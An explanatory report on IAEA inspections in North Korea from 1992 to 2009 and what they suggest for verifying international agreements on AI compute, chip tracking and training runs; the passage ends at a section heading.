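# Lessons from Nuclear Verification in North Korea for Agreements on AI Compute and Model Development

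## What were inspectors meant to verify in North Korea, and what would they verify under an AI agreement?

Nuclear verification means checking whether a state is keeping its promises about its nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, does most of this work. It uses accounting, inspections and instruments, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. North Korea let IAEA inspectors in under three arrangements between 1992 and 2009, and all three broke down. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no inspector has worked there since April 2009.

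Some advocates of international rules on artificial intelligence want rules that outsiders can check. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked governments in September 2026 to work out how to verify what AI models can do. Nuclear safeguards are the obvious system to copy. North Korea is the case where inspectors tried to apply them to a noncooperative state, meaning one that joins an agreement, or is asked to join, and withholds the access or information needed to check it. How much of that experience applies to AI depends first on what inspectors are meant to verify.

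### Plutonium and enriched uranium

A simple nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Obtaining either material is the hard part of building a bomb, so safeguards focus on these materials and mostly do not cover warhead designs.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when atoms of uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, absorb neutrons. To obtain it, an operator runs the reactor for a time, removes the spent fuel and lets it cool, then reprocesses it by dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the intensely radioactive waste. North Korea built facilities for the whole process at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. According to the IAEA, it began work in 1979 on a small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, which started up in 1986. It built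 a plant to make the fuel in the same period, and around 1987 it began building a reprocessing plant, which it calls the Radiochemical Laboratory.

The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want about 90 percent. A centrifuge is a tall rotor that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each machine enriches the gas slightly and passes it to the next, and enough machines in sequence will reach weapons grade. The same machines, arranged a little differently, make power-reactor fuel at 3 to 5 percent, so inspectors who find a centrifuge cannot tell from that alone whether it is meant for fuel or weapons.

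Enrichment is also much easier to hide than running a reactor or reprocessing its fuel. A reactor releases a lot of heat, and reprocessing releases detectable gases and leaves long-lived radioactive waste. A centrifuge hall uses a modest amount of electricity, emits very little and fits inside an ordinary industrial building. The IAEA now monitors North Korea from outside the country, partly through commercial satellite images. For the year to August 2024, its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) uses the small reactor's cooling water to identify eleven shutdowns of a few days each and a longer one of up to 26 days. At a newer reactor next door, analysts inferred the start-up partly from ice melting in the river during a cold spell in December 2023. At Kangson, a suspected enrichment site near Pyongyang, the agency has observed a security perimeter,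 a new annex and buildings that share features with the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but it cannot confirm what happens inside the buildings.

### From the declaration to the Security Council

Verification starts with a declaration, the state's own list of the material, equipment, sites and past activities that the agreement covers. North Korea submitted its first full declaration in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that it did not match their measurements.

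Inspectors then visit the listed sites and do something close to stocktaking. They count and weigh, they read the operator's books, and for each plant and each period they work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

If the operator is honest and the instruments are perfect, the answer is zero. In practice, scales have errors and material sticks in pipes, so inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than these can explain. Carefully falsified records also balance, so inspectors take samples of material, waste, or dust wiped from surfaces and send them to laboratories. The mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel sat in the reactor and when the operator separated the plutonium, and the operator can't change it as easily as the records.

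Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Anyone with cutters can remove a seal, but the next inspector will notice. Together with the visits, seals and cameras give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the controlled items are and what people did with them. If the record is broken, inspectors have to measure everything again, which they can do only if the evidence still exists.

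When the numbers don't match, inspectors ask for explanations, then for records, then to inspect again. If that fails, the IAEA may request a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and can include places the state never listed. North Korea refused one in February 1993. Inspectors cannot force their way in, so after a refusal they can only report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

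The Board did so on 1 April 1993, finding that "the Agency is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It acted because North Korea had made it impossible to rule out diversion, not because anyone had proved that the country had made a weapon or moved material towards one. Six weeks later the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, but it refused to do so.

All these steps involve testing a declaration for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on it. Inspectors can establish correctness by visiting the listed sites and taking measurements. They can't establish completeness this way, however many declared sites they visit, because the missing sites are not on the list. For that, they need either a right to go elsewhere or a reason to suspect a particular building. The reason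 may come from a mismatch in their own samples or from national technical means, which are the satellites and other intelligence that a state uses without asking the inspected state's permission. Inspectors are looking for an undeclared facility, a site that the state has not declared although the agreement requires it to.

In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify that North Korea's 1992 report was correct and complete, even though the nuclear programme had only one main site. North Korea never agreed to discuss the schedule, and the agency still has not verified that the report was correct or that it was complete.

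### What North Korea accepted, and how each arrangement ended

Inspectors' powers depend on the agreement they work under. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) describes three types of arrangement. Comprehensive safeguards cover all of a state's present and future nuclear material, and give inspectors both the right and the duty to look for anything undeclared. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires these safeguards for every member without nuclear weapons. Item-specific safeguards cover only the reactors or materials that an agreement names. Situation-specific arrangements contain whatever terms the negotiators could get, as with Iraq after the Gulf War or the 2015 Iran deal.

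North Korea has been subject to each of these arrangements. In 1977 it accepted item-specific safeguards on a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. When it joined the NPT in December 1985, it had 18 months to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. The two later arrangements were freezes designed specifically for North Korea. The first came from the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which the United States agreed to arrange modern power reactors for North Korea in return for a halt to its plutonium plants. The second came from the Six-Party Talks among China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas.

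| Arrangement | What inspectors could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement, in force April 1992 | All nuclear material in the country | North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993 and then confined inspectors to limited tasks |
| Freeze, November 1994 to December 2002 | Five frozen facilities, and four others at Yongbyon | After a US accusation of secret enrichment, North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors |
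| Shutdown, July 2007 to April 2009 | The same five facilities, and a fuel store | North Korea announced that it would restart everything and stopped cooperating |
| No inspectors, since April 2009 | Nothing inside the country | Has not ended |

The mandate in the middle column gets smaller each time. During the 1994 freeze, as Carlson points out, the IAEA had no authority to check anything outside Yongbyon except one unfinished reactor at Taechon, at least until the promised power reactors were well advanced. The 2007 arrangement had the same gap. From 1994 onwards, negotiators had put off the question of completeness, so better instruments would not have helped.

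Carlson thinks inspectors with a narrow mandate can verify a limited promise if everyone is clear about what was promised. He expects any future deal to keep North Korea's military material off limits to them for some time. But he also considers a willingness to declare every enrichment and reprocessing plant the minimum for a lasting agreement. These views are in some tension, because the value of a full declaration depends on whether someone can find a plant that was left out. Carlson wants some measures against undeclared activity, but not a general licence to search. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would also have to decide very early how far inspectors could look for undeclared activity.

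### What an AI agreement could limit

It is less obvious what inspectors would count under an AI agreement. People worry about what a model can do or might do, but outsiders cannot yet check either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, reports that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own most advanced models. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything to a rival. Inspectors would therefore have nothing to measure under a treaty clause that banned "dangerous models".

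The scientists focus on the hardware instead. AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and the calculations those chips perform. The most advanced models need enormous amounts of compute, and by the board's figures that amount doubled about every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large buildings that outsiders can find. They are also harder to copy than algorithms or data sets because making them requires a factory, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones. In theory, chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium because they are scarce, physical and countable.

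An agreement could regulate compute in several ways. It could cap the number of chips each country holds, which would require a chain of custody, a record that follows each chip from factory to data centre to disposal. It could require states to declare every data centre above a certain size and open it to visits. Or it could set a compute threshold, a limit or reporting duty that applies once the total number of operations used to train a model passes a stated figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run. This notification would serve as a declaration, as in nuclear agreements, and the company that owns the chips would make the first check by confirming that it had been filed before switching them on.

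The last option is to ban certain kinds of development at any scale, such as training a model to design weapons or letting AI systems build their own successors. This would address people's fears most directly, but it would be the hardest to verify by counting chips, because banned and permitted projects can use the same chips in the same building. Similarly, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

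### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The developer feeds in text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, has the model predict the next token, and adjusts every parameter to make the prediction slightly better. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

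A standard rule of thumb gives the cost of each. Making one prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the correction takes about 4 more. So for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

running ≈ 2 × N operations for each token

In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those in use. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Generating a reply of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, takes 5.6 × 10^14, less than one sixty-billionth as many. Training is a single huge project that one organisation has to plan, whereas running the model involves many tiny jobs that, with enough customers, can easily require more computation in total than training did.

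A threshold on training relies on the difference between training a model and running it, which is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers build their best models, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the chip time is spent running the model to produce these attempts, so an inspector who sees a data centre producing answers all day cannot rule out training.

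Nvidia's H100 chip, on the market since 2022, is a useful unit for converting compute thresholds into numbers of chips and buildings. Its headline speed is about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If 40 percent of the headline speed is useful work, one H100-class chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Newer chips are several times faster, so anyone counting them should first convert them into H100 equivalents.

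Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer could reach it with about 29,000 such chips in 100 days, 290,000 in ten days, or 2,900 in a little under three years. Inspectors therefore need to know both the number of chips and how long they run. The threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

The nuclear procedure can be applied to an invented case in which a state declares 50,000 chips and a single training run of 5 × 10^25 operations over 100 days. The chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in that time, which leaves about 1.2 × 10^26, more than enough for a second run above the threshold. The operator says the chips were serving customers or idle. To test whether the declaration is correct, inspectors would have to check that explanation against logs and data, because a chip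 that has finished a calculation holds no equivalent of spent fuel. They would also have to test whether the declaration is complete by looking for undeclared chips in other buildings.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that checks of this kind are still immature for use between rivals. Chips and their software would need protection against tampering, and a developer can avoid location-based controls by renting computing capacity in another country. Expert opinion on building verification features into chips ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board also expects resistance from states that fear inspectors will learn other secrets. Arms control agreements can partly address that fear through managed access, in which inspections follow rules that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

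### What governments have promised by late 2026

No agreement that includes both the United States and China appears to give anyone the right to inspect chips, data centres or training runs. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such talks must not drift towards global governance.

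In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave this account but described no way to check the promise. It is hard to think of one, because counting chips would not show who makes a decision inside a command post. On wider rules, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

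Nine other governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, have gone further in their written commitments. On 9 November 2026, they signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to keep the ability to shut a model down, even during training. The declaration provides for independent evaluators and national oversight, though it qualifies a fair number of provisions with "where appropriate". It does not provide for states to inspect one another.

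Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Founding an organisation does not by itself give its staff a right of entry. The IAEA has had a statute since the 1950s, but it still needs a safeguards agreement with a state before its inspectors can start work there. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is legally binding, but it relies on its parties' own reports and lets them exclude national security.

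There is more checking within countries, but it covers companies and is done by regulators or by auditors the companies hire. The accord that six American firms signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a firm that ignores it.

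The firmest international limits on compute are controls that the United States imposed without negotiation. It decides which chips China may buy, and AsiaOne reported that as of November the best one allowed was Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. That month the United States also moved to restrict Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build up its own chip industry. Because China never agreed to these controls, it has no obligation to declare the chips it has bought or made.

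## How was North Korea's 1992 declaration found to be wrong, and why was it never put right?

North Korea's declaration of 4 May 1992 was in some ways surprisingly frank. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that until then the agency officially knew only of the Soviet-supplied research reactor and its test assembly. North Korea now listed the 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel plant, two much larger reactors under construction and the Radiochemical Laboratory. It also volunteered that it had already separated some plutonium, and the dispute that followed was about how much. North Korea declared roughly 100 grams, too little for a bomb, and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor.

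Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, toured Yongbyon that same month. His hosts told him that they had separated a few grams in an experiment in the mid-1970s and had then started building an industrial plant without first building a pilot plant. Blix repeated this account in a briefing to the UN Security Council, and the IAEA (1993) published the text. North Korea also invited agency officials to visit any site, whether or not it was on the list, but withdrew the offer within a year.

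### How many separations?

Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium through built-in gloves. The operators cooperated but were badly prepared. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that technicians had to improvise a way into the most radioactive waste, and that North Korean officials said some of the technicians received excessive radiation doses. By July 1992, the laboratory results contradicted the declaration.

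One contradiction was about dates. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium starts with almost none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate. After t years,

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1

where λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life of plutonium-241. With a half-life of 14.3 years, λ is about 0.0485 per year, and the ratio is 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. In the summer of 1992, plutonium from one operation in the spring of 1990 should have given a ratio a little over 0.10 wherever inspectors found it.

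Albright confirms that the agency dated the swipes this way. It used a particle technique that analysts had developed for Iraq after the Gulf War and that could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium. Albright's equation uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which would shift a two-year-old date by about two months, too little to confuse one year with another. The measurements were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

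Cleaning seemed unlikely to be an innocent explanation for the inconsistency. The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have removed more of one element than the other and made the plutonium look older or younger than it was. But the agency found the same kind of inconsistency in swipes from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents.

The waste revealed a second contradiction. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Extracting the plutonium from the fuel does not change this mixture, so a batch of plutonium and the traces left in its waste should have the same proportions. At Yongbyon the proportions differed, and Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". Each had to have a match somewhere, which meant that more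 plutonium and more waste existed. The isotopes also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea had said.

North Korea offered explanations for some of the discrepancies. It said that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials accepted that such explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies. But these could not explain the glove-box dates, and North Korea produced few operating records to support any of its claims.

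### Grams or kilograms

None of these measurements showed how much plutonium was missing. An isotope ratio is the same for a speck as for a lump, so a swipe can show that a batch existed and roughly when someone purified it without giving any idea of its size. The calculation that would give the size has two parts:

plutonium = plutonium per tonne of fuel × tonnes of fuel dissolved

Albright used the proportions of plutonium isotopes in the samples to work out that the fuel held between 0.27 and 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. North Korea declared only damaged rods, which he put at about 70. They weighed less than half a tonne and contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the operators said they had recovered 90. But the reactor held about 50 tonnes of fuel. If the operators had emptied half or all of it during a long shutdown in 1989, they would have removed 7 to 14 kilograms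 of plutonium, and the isotopes in a swipe sample would look much the same as if they had removed only the damaged rods.

Albright allowed for losses of 10 percent and arrived at an upper estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for one bomb and perhaps two. He warned that such estimates might be high because analysts did not want to guess too low. The length of the shutdown was also uncertain. The US defence secretary had publicly said 100 days, but another official told Albright it was nearer 70, which might have been long enough to replace only half to two-thirds of the fuel. The agency's inspectors also had a much less alarming scenario, in which North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet research reactor than it had admitted. That would have added at most a few tens of grams of plutonium.

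To choose between these possibilities, inspectors needed to find the rest of the waste. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would have produced about 20 cubic metres, and Albright's upper estimate would have produced 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, enough at the top end to fill an Olympic swimming pool. Waste on that scale needs purpose-built tanks, which in turn need a building or a large hole in the ground.

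### Two places to store waste

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two places that were not on its list. They concluded that the first had nothing to do with nuclear work. The second, which they visited on 14 September, was a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their guides told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. They had brought no instruments that could have detected a basement.

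Soon afterwards the United States gave the agency satellite photographs taken over several years. Early pictures showed the same building with two storeys. By the time of the later ones, builders had banked earth against the lower storey, hiding it. Albright says the photographs also showed two trenches running from the laboratory to the building, which suggested buried pipes. Blix told the Security Council that the construction and layout of the hidden storey strongly suggested a nuclear waste store.

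The photographs also led the agency to an outdoor site across the road from a waste store that North Korea had declared. The site had a concrete structure whose pattern of round and square holes matched the waste sites that usually accompany Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one outside Baghdad that the agency knew well. Workers had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. Blix said they did this in the autumn of 1992, in the middle of the inspections, but a US official told Albright that both sites had been camouflaged shortly before the inspections began. Blix's date would make the concealment more brazen, but either date is hard to explain if the site was an ordinary military store.

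### The special inspection

The agency first tried to get in without a confrontation. In Vienna in early December 1992, Blix asked to return to the building under North Korea's standing invitation and take samples. The North Koreans replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit, but they didn't refuse. Later that month Blix wrote that the agency wanted only to find out what the spaces under the floor were for. A senior delegation went to Pyongyang in January, followed by an inspection team that spent nearly two weeks in discussions. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, the first such request by a director general for an undeclared location.

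His legal position was weaker than the word "inspection" suggests. The safeguards agreement, reproduced in *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allowed special inspections whenever the agency considered its information inadequate. But the agency first had to consult the state, and access to additional places was to be "in agreement with" the state. If they disagreed, the Board of Governors could declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. The Board did this on 25 February, without a vote, after a closed session in which its members looked at the photographs. North Korea still refused, and the procedure provided no further step.

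North Korea gave two main reasons for refusing inspection of the two sites. The first was that both were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Blix answered that the presence of soldiers or military equipment did not exempt a building inside a nuclear research centre from inspection when there was evidence of nuclear waste there. Otherwise, any state could block inspection of a building by parking a military truck in it. He offered to discuss arrangements that would protect genuine military secrets but still allow sampling, a form of managed access. North Korea did not take up the offer. A government with real military secrets in the building would have had good reason to negotiate the details. North Korea's refusal to discuss them therefore counts against its claim, though it doesn't disprove it.

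North Korea's other objection was that the photographs came from the United States, which was still formally at war with it and had troops across the border. It argued that nothing in the IAEA's statute or the safeguards agreement allowed inspectors to use a third country's intelligence, and that the pictures were forgeries anyway. The fullest statement of its case is a foreign ministry memorandum, which its UN ambassador sent to the Security Council with *Letter Dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994). In it, the ministry also accuses agency officials of leaking confidential findings to Washington, and of pressing for a special inspection after six rounds of visits when more than a hundred rounds elsewhere had not led to one.

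The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The timing supports this. The laboratory results conflicted with North Korea's declaration in July 1992, before the agency had the photographs, and would have done so without them. Still, without the photographs inspectors would have known that some waste was missing but not where to look. North Korea was right that American intelligence had chosen the two sites. An inspection would have been the obvious way to show that the pictures were fake, and only North Korea could allow one.

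On 10 March 1993 North Korea declined to receive inspectors, citing "Team Spirit", a joint exercise by US and South Korean forces, and the "state of semi-war" that it had declared in response. Two days later it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused access, both to the two sites and for the ordinary inspections that the agreement also required. In May the Security Council passed a resolution by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no penalty.

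### Inspections on North Korea's terms

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. It then claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and said it owed the agency only what it called continuity of safeguards. In practice, inspectors could keep the cameras and seals working so that nobody diverted material from then on, but they could not investigate anything that had happened earlier.

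The agency rejected this. It held that the safeguards agreement remained fully in force and that the extent of its inspections could not depend on the progress of North Korea's talks with the United States. But it kept accepting the visits North Korea offered. In May 1993 inspectors serviced equipment at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. In August North Korea at first agreed only to let them change the tapes and batteries, and they left with their work partly done. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), talks in Pyongyang that September made no progress because the North Koreans would not discuss the inconsistencies until the agency had apologised for the special inspection request and rescinded the Board's resolutions.

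In the memorandum he sent, Pak used these visits to argue, in effect, that the agency did not really believe the whole agreement was in force, since its inspectors had come only to change tapes. This was a fair point in bargaining, though not in law. Each limited visit preserved some information that the agency would otherwise have lost, but it also made the next limited visit look normal. In December 1993 Blix reported that the system could no longer provide "any meaningful assurance" even about the declared plants.

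In February 1994 the IAEA and North Korea agreed a detailed list of tasks at all seven declared facilities, but avoided the question of which legal rules covered the tasks. Inspectors arrived in March and worked through the list until they reached the Radiochemical Laboratory, where the North Koreans would not let them take swipe samples from the glove-box area or make some of the radiation measurements. According to the memorandum, North Korea refused because the swipes related to the old inconsistencies and the agency would have used them to produce new ones.

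The agency also needed the swipes for a more immediate purpose, to check whether anyone had run the plant while inspectors were away. Their equipment couldn't settle this, because inspectors had found broken seals and gaps in the camera record for the period since February 1993. They were also surprised to find a second processing line close to completion. North Korea eventually allowed the missing work in May as "a special exception". The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that the early results showed no sign that anyone had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. Evidence left in the walls and pipes could therefore partly fill the gap in the record for 1993. For the years before 1992, the best evidence outside the waste sites was in the reactor.

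### The fuel rods

In the spring of 1994 the reactor held about 7,700 fuel rods, each half a metre long, stacked up to ten high in 812 vertical channels. North Korea maintained that this was the reactor's first load of fuel and that all but the damaged rods had been there since 1986. If that was true, nobody could have taken kilograms of plutonium out of the reactor, so any missing amount had to be small. If the operators had replaced the fuel in 1989, most of the rods would have been there for only five years.

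The agency wanted to settle this by setting aside a few hundred rods from particular positions in the core, under seal, and measuring them later. The positions mattered because a reactor irradiates its fuel unevenly. Albright notes that fuel near the centre accumulates several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge, and North Korea had said that one side of this reactor ran cooler than the other in its early years. A lightly irradiated rod might therefore have sat at the edge since 1986 or in the middle for a much shorter time. If inspectors knew a rod's position, they could compare its irradiation with what eight years there should have produced. They could also look for groups of rods less irradiated than their neighbours, which a partial replacement would probably have left.

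The agency had sent North Korea its requirements for the refuelling in February 1993. On 19 April 1994 North Korea gave notice that it would refuel soon, and on 12 May it announced that it had already begun. The agency called this a serious violation and asked for a pause. North Korea let inspectors watch but did not let them select any rods. It had earlier spoken of taking two months, but it worked around the clock with a second unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by 27 May nearly half the fuel was out.

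That day North Korea presented its own method, which the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) sets out. Operators would put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and record where every basket went in the cooling pond. Someone could later measure the gamma radiation at both ends of each rod, calculate how neutrons had been distributed along the channels, and use both results to work out where each rod had been in the core. North Korea said it had tested this method. It would take more work than selecting rods from the core, but would postpone the actual verification until the "unique status" had ended.

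The agency found that later measurements would have "no practical value", because they would depend on operators' records that nobody could verify and because it would be impossible to reconstruct the arrangement of the rods. The method also looks somewhat circular, since an analyst who places a rod by its radiation has to assume how the reactor had run and how long the fuel had been inside, which were the facts in dispute. Pak Yong Nam, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, protested in a telex printed in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). He wrote that inspectors had confirmed the records every day, and that the agency had turned down a North Korean offer, made in February 1993, to let it resolve the inconsistencies by checking the fuel at the next refuelling. He said the agency had chosen to pursue the special inspection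 instead. If that is accurate, the agency passed up a promise that might have been useful, although what North Korea did with the fuel a year later suggests that relying on that promise would have been unwise.

The Security Council urged North Korea on 30 May to unload in a way that kept the measurements possible. The agency offered three ways, but North Korea rejected them all, saying its status did not permit such inspections. On 2 June Blix reported that the agency had lost the chance to select the rods. According to Hansard (1994), he told the Council the next day that no technical or safety reason had required North Korea to start unloading in May or prevented it from stopping.

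The rods were still at the bottom of a pond, under the agency's cameras, so inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody was removing them. But they had lost the record of where each rod had been, and no later concession by North Korea could restore it. The refuelling therefore differed from the dispute over the waste sites, where North Korea could still have changed its mind and let inspectors in.

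### What the waste might still show

The Board suspended most of the agency's technical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and North Korea resigned from the IAEA three days later. The United States was drafting sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped to restart talks. The resulting Agreed Framework, reached in October, put off any visit to the waste sites for years. Fischer writes that Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not let it separate more. This was a defensible trade, because the 1994 fuel contained an estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium, while the disputed earlier amount was 13 at most. It also meant that nobody with leverage was still pressing North Korea for an answer about 1989.

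It may still be possible to establish the reactor's early history. North Korea reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994 in 2003, and in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (2025), Jung, Bosse and Göttsche tested whether the waste could reveal that history. They simulated two versions of events up to 2018. In one, the first load of fuel stayed in until 1994, so the waste contains five batches. In the other, the operators replaced it in 1989, which makes six. They then calculated eight isotope ratios for the mixed waste, assumed an uncertainty of 5 percent in each, and used a statistical model to infer which history fitted better. The model identified the right one both times. When they gave it false figures for how heavily the fuel had been irradiated, its estimates clustered at the edge of the permitted range nearest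 the true value, which would alert an inspector to a false declaration.

The method could not determine when each batch had left the reactor, and nobody has tried it on real waste from Yongbyon. The simulations also omit a partial replacement in 1989, which the length of the shutdown makes quite likely, and they assume that all the waste ended up in a single tank. If the operators had piped the waste from 1989 into a separate tank, a sample from the main one would contain only five batches, and North Korea's original account would appear to be true. To rule that out, inspectors would still have to see what is under the floor of the building east of the laboratory.

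## What access would inspectors need to check what an AI data centre has done?

Inspectors could still test North Korea's account of what it did in 1989 by sampling the waste at Yongbyon, more than thirty years later. An AI data centre leaves no comparable evidence. When a chip finishes one calculation, the next overwrites its memory, and the owner can edit or delete any files that remain. Inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run may find only what the owner chose to keep, even at a data centre that the state has declared and opened to them.

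Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way round this, and most later designs build on it. Chips would occasionally save evidence of what they were doing, their owner would keep records that explain the evidence, and governments would track every chip from the factory so that inspectors knew which ones to check. Shavit assumed that a cheat would break the rules only if it could keep looking compliant. North Korea fitted that description in 1992, when it let inspectors in but hid the waste sites. By 1993 it was refusing openly, and the scheme would not have stopped it. If a state refuses openly, these methods can only help inspectors establish early, and without much room for argument, what it is refusing to explain.

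Later work changed the design more than the aim. In a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubted that chips could be trusted to report their own use and assigned much of the checking to separate devices around them. In a June 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya gave up on building any chip that two rival states would both trust.

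*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that physical inspections could start immediately but that most other methods needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

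| Method | Access that inspectors need | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, checking for tampering | Entry to the halls, or delivery of chosen chips to a neutral site | Usable now |
| Logs and snapshots saved by the chips | Control over the chips' built-in software, and visits to a sample | Some parts exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | The code, the data and saved copies of the model, inside a sealed computer | Works in research, but researchers have also fooled it |
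| Network taps | Guarded devices on the cables, and the owner's copy of the traffic | Components on sale, whole system only designed |
| Power measurement | Meters that the owner cannot tamper with | Meters exist; tests so far use single chips or simulations |
| Trusted computers | A room or building that both sides can inspect and guard | Not built for this purpose |

Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors in North Korea lacked that access, so an agreement with a similar state could not rely on access to fill gaps in technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the technical options, leaves legal and sovereignty objections out of its assessment, which are the objections North Korea raised in 1993.

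### Finding one chip that took part

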